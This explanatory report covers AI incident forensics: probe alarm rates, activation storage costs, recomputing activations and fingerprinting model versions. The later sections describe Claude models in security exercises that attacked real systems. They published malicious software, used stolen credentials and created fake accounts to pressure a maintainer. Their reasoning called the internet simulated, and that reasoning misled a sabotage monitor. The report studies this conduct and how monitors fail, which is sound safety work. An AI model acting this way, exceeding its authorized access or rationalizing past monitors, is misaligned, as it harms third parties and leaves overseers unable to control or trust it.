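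Anthropic still uses this approach in production, where tools that translate internal activity into text now underlie some monitors, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anthropic uses them this early because models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites forensic work, because investigations of misbehavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

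### How much a saved score would prove

Even if a developer saved a score for each turn and gave it to an incident tracker, the tracker would still need data on how often the score is high when nothing is wrong.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a probe can rank cases well and still fail as an alarm. In one test, a probe had to predict whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B would carry out malicious instructions planted in a tool result it had just read. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful attempt would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 92% of the time. But at a fixed threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on new data.

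Gao had set a minimum of 40 harmful cases beforehand, so by the study's own standard this test was too small to establish how well the probe detects harm. Probes in two other settings did better, catching 64% and 72% of positive cases at a 5% threshold. Those rates are useful for a monitor that can refer doubtful cases to a person, but they are a weak basis for concluding afterward that a particular state was present.

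Long conversations make false alarms more likely. If a harmless turn has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten turns is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Over the companion's sixty turns it is about 95%. Real turns are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different. A coder who hears that "the hostility monitor fired during the conversation" therefore learns very little without the false-alarm rate for whole conversations. Gao calculates that setting a threshold that keeps false alarms under 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent harmless cases. For the companion, those would have to be 59 other long, emotional conversations with the same model.

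### Which records survive

Companies disclose much more about how long they keep text than about what they keep from inside the model. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it says is to detect new attacks and reduce false positives. It says it deletes the data afterwards and does not train on it. Paying customers could opt out of retention with earlier Claude models, so even Anthropic may have no transcript of some conversations.

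In 2025, Anthropic's privacy pages allowed it to keep safety classification scores for up to seven years, compared with up to two years for the text of flagged conversations. That wording could cover classifiers that read activations as well as those that read text. It is unclear from the wording whether Anthropic keeps a probe's score for each token or only a final verdict on the conversation.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not appear to have said publicly whether they save raw activations from ordinary conversations. The cost makes it very unlikely that any of them saves everything, but they could be keeping samples, or activations from flagged exchanges, without outsiders knowing. Developers do hold some activations for research. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations they collected by running prompts through the model. Some of these prompts were samples of real user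 traffic with personal details removed, but the researchers ran the saved text again rather than recording activations during live conversations.

Other gaps matter just as much for coding incidents. Companies have not generally published the thresholds of their live probes, the normal range of the scores, or how the scores are linked to model versions. There is also no public record of any of the three companies running a probe for hostility or flattery on consumer conversations. If none does, no such score exists for the companion, however long the companies keep their data.

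### What full storage would cost

The size of an activation archive is easy to work out for a model whose dimensions are public. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 8,192 numbers each, and each number normally takes two bytes:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

The activations from a 10,000-token conversation would take up 13 GB, and those from a trillion tokens would take up 1.3 exabytes, or 1.3 billion gigabytes. These figures include only the residual stream after each layer. The intermediate results within the layers would add several times as much.

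An archive of one layer would be 80 times smaller, at 16 KB per token. The KV cache falls in between, at about 0.33 MB per token, because each of the 80 layers stores 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value. The table compares these with the text, at four bytes per token, and with a single two-byte score. The costs are based on two cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what large cloud companies have charged for ordinary storage in recent years.

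| Stored for each token | Size per token | 10,000 tokens | 1 trillion tokens | Cost per month for 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 13 GB | 1.3 exabytes | $26 million |
| KV cache | 0.33 MB | 3.3 GB | 0.33 exabytes | $6.6 million |
| Residual stream, one layer | 16 KB | 164 MB | 16 petabytes | $330,000 |
| Text | 4 bytes | 40 KB | 4 terabytes | $80 |
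| One probe score | 2 bytes | 20 KB | 2 terabytes | $40 |

A trillion tokens is not much for a large provider. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, and the number has probably grown since. If all of that traffic had gone through a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B, one month's activations would fill 1.7 billion terabytes and cost about $34 billion a month to store. Storing one layer would cost about $430 million a month, and storing one score per token about $52,000. These figures are only a guide to scale, because much of Google's traffic goes to models of other sizes and a company's own disks cost it less than the list price. Totals like Google's may also count the earlier turns of a conversation again with each new message, whereas an archive could store them once.

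Storing Llama's full activations for a million tokens would cost $26 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, according to iTnews. Anthropic has not published the model's dimensions, but if they are at least as large as Llama's, a month of storage would cost more than twice what the customer paid for the input. The slowest archive storage, at around a tenth of a cent per gigabyte, would reduce the $26 to about $1.30. Keeping only one layer in ordinary storage would cost 33 cents a month.

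Moving the data would also be a problem. A server that reads 10,000 prompt tokens a second would have to copy 13 GB off its accelerators every second while the same chips are serving customers. Google's researchers had a smaller version of this problem with activations from just one layer. The activations for long prompts did not fit in TPU memory, so they had to move data in and out, and training a probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as on short ones.

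Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that a bank would find even text logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool use by its agents impractically expensive to retain and process. Raw storage can't be the main expense, because it costs $80 a month for a trillion tokens. Most of the cost must come from collecting the logs from the several companies that each hold a part, and from indexing, securing and reviewing them. An activation archive would have the same expenses, plus a storage bill about 330,000 times as large as the one for text.

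Cost is therefore a good reason not to keep every activation from every conversation, but it doesn't justify keeping nothing. Scores cost less to store than the text they describe, and a developer could save full activations for a small share of exchanges, such as those its monitors flag. The cheapest option may be to store no activations and recompute them when an investigator asks. As Gao notes, a fixed model's activations follow from its input, so a developer may be able to do this if it keeps the weights and the exact text, which takes four bytes a token.

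## Can the activations be recomputed from a saved transcript?

A developer can recompute the companion's activations if it still has the original weights and the exact input. An investigator gives the model the whole conversation as input, including the model's own replies, and records the activations for each token. This involves no random sampling because the model doesn't generate new tokens. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a reply produces the same activations, apart from rounding, whether the model is generating it or processing it as input.

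Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues tested whether activations can be recomputed from saved text in *TOPLOC* (2025), while developing a way to check that a company is running the model it advertises. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write replies one token at a time, then ran the finished texts through it in a single pass. They compared the 128 largest activations in the last layer at the 2,048th token. Across 2,000 prompts, 99.5% of these activations had the same exponent in both runs, so they agreed in size to within a factor of two. Where the exponents matched, the remaining digits differed only slightly.

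### Replaying the companion's evening

If the developer agreed to investigate, it could proceed as follows:

1. Find the exact model version that answered the sixtieth message, using the server's log, and load its weights. If the start-up had customized the model, load its adapter too (a small set of extra weights added to a shared model).
2. Rebuild the input as the model received it, with the system prompt, the earlier turns, any hidden reasoning and the markers between turns. The best source is a saved list of token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens inside the software.
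3. Add the hostile reply and run the whole sequence through the model once, without generating anything. Save the residual stream at the layer that the hostility vector applies to.
4. Average the activations over the reply's tokens and project the result onto the vector, which must come from the same version of the model.
5. Check the probability that the model gives to each recorded token. If many are extremely low, the input is probably incomplete, or someone has altered the transcript.
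6. Repeat this for the other fifty-nine replies, and for ordinary conversations to get a baseline.

The computation is cheap. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. For 10,000 tokens and a model with 70 billion parameters, that makes

2 × 70 billion × 10,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations.

Comparing the tokens with one another adds roughly a tenth to the computation for a model shaped like Llama 3.1 70B. A data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's H100 can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run takes about four seconds of GPU time. The weights fill 140 GB, more than one such GPU can hold, and loading them may well take longer than the calculation. Reading a finished text is also faster than writing it, because the chip can process many tokens at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports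 that it is typically three to five times as fast.

One pass yields scores for all sixty turns if the server only added text to the end of the conversation. But *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes serving systems that rebuild the conversation from stored messages at every turn and convert it into tokens again. At turn sixty, the model may therefore have received a slightly different version of turn twelve than the one it wrote. To get exact scores, the investigator would need a separate pass for each turn. These passes would total about 300,000 tokens and take only about two minutes of GPU time, but recovering the inputs is likely to take much longer.

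### What has to survive

| What must survive | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Exact token IDs | The software may split some words differently, which changes the activations at those tokens and slightly affects later ones |
| System prompt and saved memories | Activations change throughout the conversation, and a score caused by a harsh prompt may look like drift |
| Hidden reasoning | The recomputed state lacks whatever the model had worked out before it replied |
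| Images and tool results | The model processes a reply about a picture or web page without having received it |
| Record of any shortening of the conversation | The model receives early turns that it no longer had when it replied |
| Exact weights and adapters | The score describes a different model |
| Numerical precision | Activations shift, slightly between common formats and more if the live model used heavily compressed weights |
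| Expert routing, in models that have it | Some tokens pass through different parts of the network |

A transcript saved without its token IDs can usually be converted back into nearly the same tokens. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, describe a model that can write "The" as a single token or as "T" followed by "he". Software that converts the text back into tokens will always choose the single token. When they converted the outputs of four models to text and back, at most 5.2% of a model's outputs and 0.08% of its tokens changed. *Look It Up* (2026) cites a higher rate for the older Llama 2 7B, with under 0.3% of tokens changed but at least one change in 33.6% of 200-token texts. A few changed tokens should hardly affect a score averaged over a whole reply, though neither work reports measurements of persona scores.

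Missing reasoning is a bigger problem, and the start-up may never have had it. Anthropic gives customers at most a summary of Claude's reasoning and an encrypted copy of the full text, which their software sends back on later turns. A start-up using Claude could save this copy but not read it. Anthropic could presumably decrypt it during an investigation if it still had the key.

Long conversations may also be compacted, meaning that software replaces earlier turns with something shorter to save space. OpenAI offers a version that produces an encrypted item that people are not meant to interpret. If the companion's server had compacted the first forty turns, the model would no longer have had their full text at turn sixty. Running the complete, accurate transcript would then produce activations that never occurred in the original conversation.

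*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on training a model for office work, describes a system that keeps nearly everything an investigator would need. It records the input and output token IDs, the model version, and the text before and after each summary or deletion. It also saves the state of files and outside services. Recomputation doesn't require that state, but resampling (restarting the model from some point in the transcript to get a new continuation) does, because the new continuation may use tools differently.

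Expert routing can make recomputed activations differ from the originals in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of the many sub-networks, or experts, in a layer. A component called a router scores the experts and picks the highest-scoring ones. When two experts are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the same text through different software. About 10% of the routers picked different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

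The effect on the model's output was much smaller than one would expect from those percentages. The average gap between the two programs' token probabilities was about 2.4 times as large as for a similar model without experts, and reusing the recorded routing removed most of the excess. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) also describes reusing recorded routing. A developer could save the routing for Qwen3-30B-A3B in 384 bytes per token, using one byte for each chosen expert. Rerunning the conversation on the original serving software would probably also reduce the mismatch.

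### Why identical input gives slightly different numbers

Even with the right weights and tokens, two runs rarely match exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single activation.

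Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects how the chip divides up its sums, which changes the order of the additions. The companion's activations at turn sixty therefore depended very slightly on how many other people were using the server.

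The lab sent Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the software set to always choose the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the faster of two versions of these routines, compared with 26 seconds without them.

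LMSYS, which develops serving software, built on this work in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The results can still change from one type of GPU to another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that gives identical numbers on different types of GPU, but a developer couldn't use it to recover the exact rounding of a conversation that ran on ordinary software.

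### Rounding errors and newly written text

An investigator can get a useful score from recomputed activations that don't exactly match the originals. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three open-weight models with different batch sizes and number formats, and trained probes to classify film reviews and detect spam. With a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size altered the activations by about 1%. But when the text was identical, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed across all the comparisons.

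In the toy model from the first section, the hostile reply (3, 5, 7) has a length of about 9.1. A 1% error has a length of about 0.09, so it can change the score of 5.8 by at most that much, while the civil and hostile means are 5 apart. In a real model, the gap between the two groups may be much smaller relative to the length of the list. The developer should run the companion's transcript several times with different batch sizes and report how much the score varies. Khatri's models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and he expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they have to make finer distinctions.

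Rounding has a much greater effect when the model writes new text. In Khatri's experiments, changing the batch size within the same 16-bit format caused 25% of pairs of runs to diverge by the twentieth generated token. Among the pairs that had diverged by then, 12.9% of probe verdicts changed. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, and the differences grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this divergence is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

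When Ong and colleagues kept the text fixed, the activations stayed close. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared generation with and without a KV cache, and in another 16-bit format the two methods produced different texts every time. This doesn't rule out recomputation, because each method generated its own continuation, so a small error could change a token and, through it, the text that followed.

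Sending the user's messages to the companion model again therefore differs from recomputation. A chatbot normally chooses its tokens partly at random, so the new conversation would soon diverge from the saved one, and the user's later messages might no longer make sense as replies. Resampling many times from turn sixty could show how often the model turns hostile in that situation, but only recomputation estimates the internal state behind the reply the user received.

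### Proving which model ran

An outsider given a recomputed score has to trust that the developer loaded the right model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard model-version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, settings and other context that produced it. A version name in a log is weaker evidence, because the developer controls both the log and what the name refers to.

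Activation fingerprints could provide part of that link. With TOPLOC, the server takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens and encodes their values and positions in a 258-byte polynomial. Someone with the weights can later run the saved tokens through the model and check whether the largest activations match. Ong and colleagues accept up to 38 mismatched floating-point exponents out of 128. In their tests with different GPUs and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches. Runs with a secretly added short system prompt telling the model to praise tacos had at least 67.

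Suppose the start-up had received a fingerprint with the sixtieth reply. If the developer later recomputed the activations with a substantially different model, the fingerprint would not match. A match would also support the scores from the middle layers, since the model computes the last layer from the earlier ones. But Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning and minor prompt edits are much harder to detect, and an unannounced update might involve such changes.

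A matching fingerprint also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could run text from anywhere through the model and produce a valid fingerprint. Their Token-DiFR method addresses this by reusing the random seed from the original conversation to check whether the model would have picked the recorded tokens. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

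None of these methods reveals a persona score. If a fingerprint of the toy model kept only the largest number, the replies (2, 1, 7) and (3, 5, 7) would have the same fingerprint, a 7 in third place, although their hostility scores are 2.0 and 5.8. TOPLOC keeps more numbers, but still discards most of the last layer and everything in the middle layers, where researchers usually look for traits. Karvonen and colleagues also offer a fingerprint made by projecting the activations onto a few random directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the hostility vector, so the projection onto it contains very little information about hostility.

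*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model training run that used TOPLOC to check work from untrusted computers. Large developers of closed models do not appear to give their customers such fingerprints.

### Updated and retired models

Dated versions of a model are easier to identify than a product like GPT-4o, which kept its name through several updates. But dated versions don't stay available. OpenAI set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, for example. After a shutdown, outsiders can no longer run even black-box tests, but the developer can still recompute activations if it has kept the weights.

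Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI's closest equivalent that year was an informal remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that it would keep GPT-4's weights on a hard drive for future historians. Anthropic's promise makes later recomputation much more plausible, but an investigator would also need the developer to have kept customers' adapters, the software that turns messages into tokens, and a record of which version answered each request.

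### Who can recompute the activations

If the companion had run on an open-weight model, the start-up could have done all of this itself, and so could anyone it gave the complete input and any adapter used. With a closed model, only someone who holds the weights can do it, and they need the start-up's logs if they have deleted the conversation. The start-up cannot recompute the activations from those logs unless the developer cooperates.

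An incident tracker has only the user's screenshots. Even with the developer's help, these would not be enough to recompute the activations at turn sixty, which also depend on the system prompt and on whatever remained of the first forty-eight turns in the model's context.

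## What did a developer find when it looked inside?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic investigated its own models with nearly all the evidence that an incident tracker lacks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. Anthropic still had the models' weights and the complete transcripts, including the hidden reasoning. It presumably recomputed the activations, since it found the incidents by searching saved transcripts. The internal readings gave some indication that the models' written reasoning left something out, but experiments on their behaviour gave much firmer results.

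### The incidents, and an explanation that did not last

All four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises that one outside partner had built. The model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a piece of secret information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its chain of thought kept describing the internet as a simulation.

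An internal research model of similar ability went looking for its target machine after that machine had shut down, and broke into an unrelated system. It had first reasoned for about 50,000 tokens about whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a replica. It stopped after it found a real company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered this incident later and has studied it in less depth.

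When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. It said Claude had apparently attacked real targets because the model believed they were part of the simulation. By 31 August the company was less sure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it suspected "motivated reasoning" but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the internet was real.

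On 9 September Anthropic withdrew the July explanation. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased toward calling the internet simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said about them. A coder who relied on the July explanation would have recorded the cause as an honest mistake, which the transcript also supported at the time.

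### Four ways to investigate a transcript

Anthropic relied mainly on reading the models' actions and the chain of thought before each one. The chain of thought shows the reasons a model gave, but models do not always write down everything that influences them.

The investigators also asked follow-up questions. They cut a transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question from a human, such as whether the systems were real, and sampled the model's answers. The wording affected the answers. For example, "What's going on?" often got a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

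They used resampling to test whether evidence about the environment affected an action. They added or changed that evidence in the transcript, let the model continue, and had another language model judge whether it still took the action. When the continuation ran for several turns, a Claude model simulated the tool outputs, which can be unrealistic and may change the model's behaviour. A resample also starts partway through the transcript, so the model may just be continuing bad behaviour that is already there.

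Finally, Anthropic used two tools that read the model's activations. Of the four methods, only this one requires access to the model's internals. A customer with a complete transcript could try follow-up questions and some resampling through an ordinary paid connection, if the developer still offered the same version of the model. But the customer could not read or edit the hidden reasoning, which several of Anthropic's experiments required.

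Anthropic trusts chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, since the company had just withdrawn a claim based on chain of thought. It also used language models to classify most of the outputs and could not check all the classifications by hand, so it has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, where a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions in the same way.

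### How the two internal tools work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), described earlier, turns activations into text. Investigators choose a token, and the NLA produces a paragraph about the activation there. They then look for descriptions that conflict with what the model wrote at that token.

The descriptions can contain invented details, and they vary from one sample to the next. Anthropic therefore ran the tool five times when it looked for signs of rationalization in a model's answer. It counted a signal as stable only if at least three of the five runs indicated rationalization at ten or more tokens of the answer.

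The template lens, or T-lens, is simpler. Researchers take a large body of text, find every place where a given word comes next, and average the model's activations just before it. They can then measure how closely any other activation resembles that average. One common measure of resemblance is the cosine:

cosine = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Suppose a toy model has three numbers per layer, and its average activation before "perhaps" is (1, 2, 2). An activation of (2, 1, 2) has a cosine of 8/9, or 0.89, with that average, so it is similar to the states that usually precede "perhaps". An activation of (2, −2, 1) has a cosine of 0. In either case the model may write a different word, so the tool might detect doubt that never appears in the text. But the score is for a single word, so it doesn't show what the doubt is about. A model that is unsure whether its next command will work might get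 the same score as one that is unsure whether the internet is real.

When both tools indicate similar concepts, Anthropic treats that as meaningful evidence that the activations encoded those concepts. This evidence is only correlational. To show that an encoded doubt affected the model's behavior, the investigators would have had to change the activations, as in steering, and none of the four methods does that.

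### What the internal readings showed

| Reading | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| T-lens: uncertainty words elevated while Mythos 5 called its environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
| NLA: "this is real" signal while Mythos 5 called its environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| NLA: stable rationalization signal when Mythos 5 told questioners that its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
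| NLA: stable rationalization signal when the internal research model said it would not attack real targets but carried on | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers that accepted the targets were real and chose to stop |

The T-lens result concerns words such as "probably" and "perhaps", which did not appear in the sentences. The difference from the control is small. If an investigator takes equal numbers of token positions from both groups and picks one where uncertainty words are elevated, it will come from a sentence about a simulation roughly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. A difference of that size can be informative across a long transcript, but it is almost no help in judging a particular sentence.

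The "this is real" signal is more striking. In one case the model wrote in its chain of thought that a payment page was simulated, while the NLA's description was that a real one had loaded. Anthropic counted only cases where the surrounding text did not contain the word "real" or question the simulation, because the tool might otherwise have picked up the signal from the text. Still, a "real" payment page can also mean one that works rather than an error message. The copy of the model that writes the descriptions might also have added "real" on its own because the page looked real. Anthropic does not report how often the signal appears when a model is working in an actual simulation, which would help in interpreting these cases.

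Anthropic itself offers a benign reading of the rationalization signals. According to some descriptions, Mythos 5 was "building a justification for continuing". In those answers, the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued with the task afterwards, so the description may just summarize the text. It would be evidence of a hidden motive only if the same signal were missing from equally argumentative answers that the model had no motive to distort.

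Anthropic did run a comparison for the internal research model. It asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on anyway, usually arguing that its targets were simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. Ten of the 210 had a stable rationalization signal. Answers in which the model acknowledged that the targets were real and chose to stop had no reliable signal.

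Anthropic does not give the number of answers in that second group, so the lack of signals there could be due to chance. If the true rate were 10 in 210 in both groups, a group of 15 answers would contain no signals about 48% of the time. The group would need at least 62 answers for that chance to fall below 5%. The comparison is also consistent with the benign reading, because an answer in which the model stops does not need a justification for continuing.

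Anthropic's tools turned up little else in the internal research model. Its original transcript had one consistent signal of rationalization, which appeared after the model had established in its reasoning that its internet access was real, while it was producing reasons to carry on. Otherwise, Anthropic found no sign in the model's reasoning that it was withholding doubts or had an unspoken belief that the environment was real. Overall, Anthropic judged the Mythos 5 readings inconclusive on their own, but weakly suggestive that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

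### How the models behaved when the evidence changed

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system, Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident to a separate instance of the model, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its chain of thought during the incident, the model had clearly treated only three outputs, or about 1%, as such evidence. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

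The comparison is not entirely fair, because the separate instances had to answer a question nobody asked the original. But even among the outputs on which the original took a position, it judged less than 2% to be real. The prompt had also falsely told the original that it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to expect a simulation. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that the set-up contributed to the models' behaviour. The set-up may explain the first few misreadings, but it does not explain well why the model went on for hours without once systematically testing whether it was in a simulation.

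The internal research model showed a smaller gap. In its chain of thought, the model treated 31% of the evidence as real while debating whether the internet was real. A separate instance that judged each item on its own treated 66% as real.

Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions changed over the incident. Shortly after it committed to publishing the malicious software, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in about 88% of answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure had fallen to about 15%. It dropped to almost zero after the software compacted the conversation, then rose to about 40% after a second compaction. Compaction changes the text the model sees but not the facts about the network, so the model's stated belief evidently depended on more than those facts. Telling the model that its answer was a private note that its operators would not read raised the rate of acknowledgement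 from 13% to 27%.

Anthropic tested the July explanation more directly by resampling from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, with added signs that the system was real. If the model attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence against that belief should have reduced the attacks. The share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the harmful course stayed at about 45%.

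When told outright in one line that the host was live on the public internet, the model did not use its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The July explanation was therefore partly right, because the model was deterred once it was certain the target was real, though strong evidence had not been enough.

A reminder of the exercise's limits also worked, though not for long. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model carries on with whatever it has been doing.

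Resampling also showed that a single transcript can mislead. The internal research model decided to stop in the original transcript, but when Anthropic restarted it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions across those stretches are closely linked, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

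The assessment reports no internal readings for Opus 4.7, but the explanation is clearer than for either of the others. In follow-up answers, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorization. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model engaged with the real site (about 67% of continuations, compared with 69% before). A banner on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a firm note in the user's turn reduced it to zero. The model's actions evidently depended on whether it had signs that the attack was off limits, which Anthropic could establish without internal readings.

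### Which method overturned the July explanation?

Anthropic credits a closer reading of the chain of thought, resampling and interpretability together, and does not call any of them decisive. Interpretability is unlikely to have contributed most, because Anthropic considers the internal readings weak. The two main findings would still stand without those readings. The finding of biased reasoning rests largely on showing Mythos 5 the evidence out of context. Resampling provides the best evidence for the finding of recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to complete a narrow task. Resampling also probably did the most to overturn the July explanation, because the behaviour stayed much the same when Anthropic changed the supposed cause.

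The chain of thought that caused the error also misled a monitor that uses a language model to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. When Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through this monitor, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A human coder with access to hidden reasoning could be misled in the same way, so it helps to read the actions first.

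### The UK institute's incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had given Mythos 5 a similar exercise in July, but with internet access deliberately turned on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed.

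The finding that the press reported from Anthropic's analysis is behavioural. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, so the attack was not a fluke, at least from that point. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's own inquiry by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. A coder can record that contradiction without making any claim about activations, because both the attacks and the statements are in the model's outputs.

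AISI was also more cautious than Anthropic at the start. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers said in August they were not yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. A database entry based on that statement would not have needed correcting.

### What a coder could record for Mythos 5

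Using the GMF scheme's modifiers, "known" and "potential", a coder could record the September findings on Mythos 5 roughly like this:

| Candidate label | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured test environment | The developer's account of the open connection | Known |
| Biased reading of evidence about the environment | 79% of outputs judged real when shown alone, about 1% in context | Known |
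| Recklessness in pursuit of the task | Attack rate unchanged by strong signs that the target was real | Known |
| Too little training on when to stop | One comparison of training runs, and the developer's own judgement | Potential |
| Unspoken doubt about the simulation | T-lens and NLA readings | Too weak for "potential" |
| Deliberate deception about what it believed | No evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest | Do not assign |

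Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. But it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that left out some exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. It later retrained the model from a midway point with a wider set of these exercises. The retrained model's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. The experiment shows that more of this training reduces the bias in simulated tests, but it cannot show that the training would have prevented the incident.

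"Biased reading of evidence" describes a pattern in the model's outputs under different conditions, so it is closer to what Ezell and colleagues call a cognitive error than to a mechanism. Of the candidates, only the unspoken doubt strictly names an internal state. A coder could mention that doubt in a free-text note, saying that the developer reports weak internal evidence for it, but no one should count it as a cause.

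### Why the companion would be harder to investigate

Anthropic's investigators had records that rarely exist for a consumer conversation. They could search about 481 million transcripts from Anthropic's tests and training for similar cases, and the company had kept the weights of an unreleased research model and an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check how it interpreted the chain of thought. For the companion that turned hostile, the public has only screenshots of a dozen turns, and the developer may already have deleted the rest.

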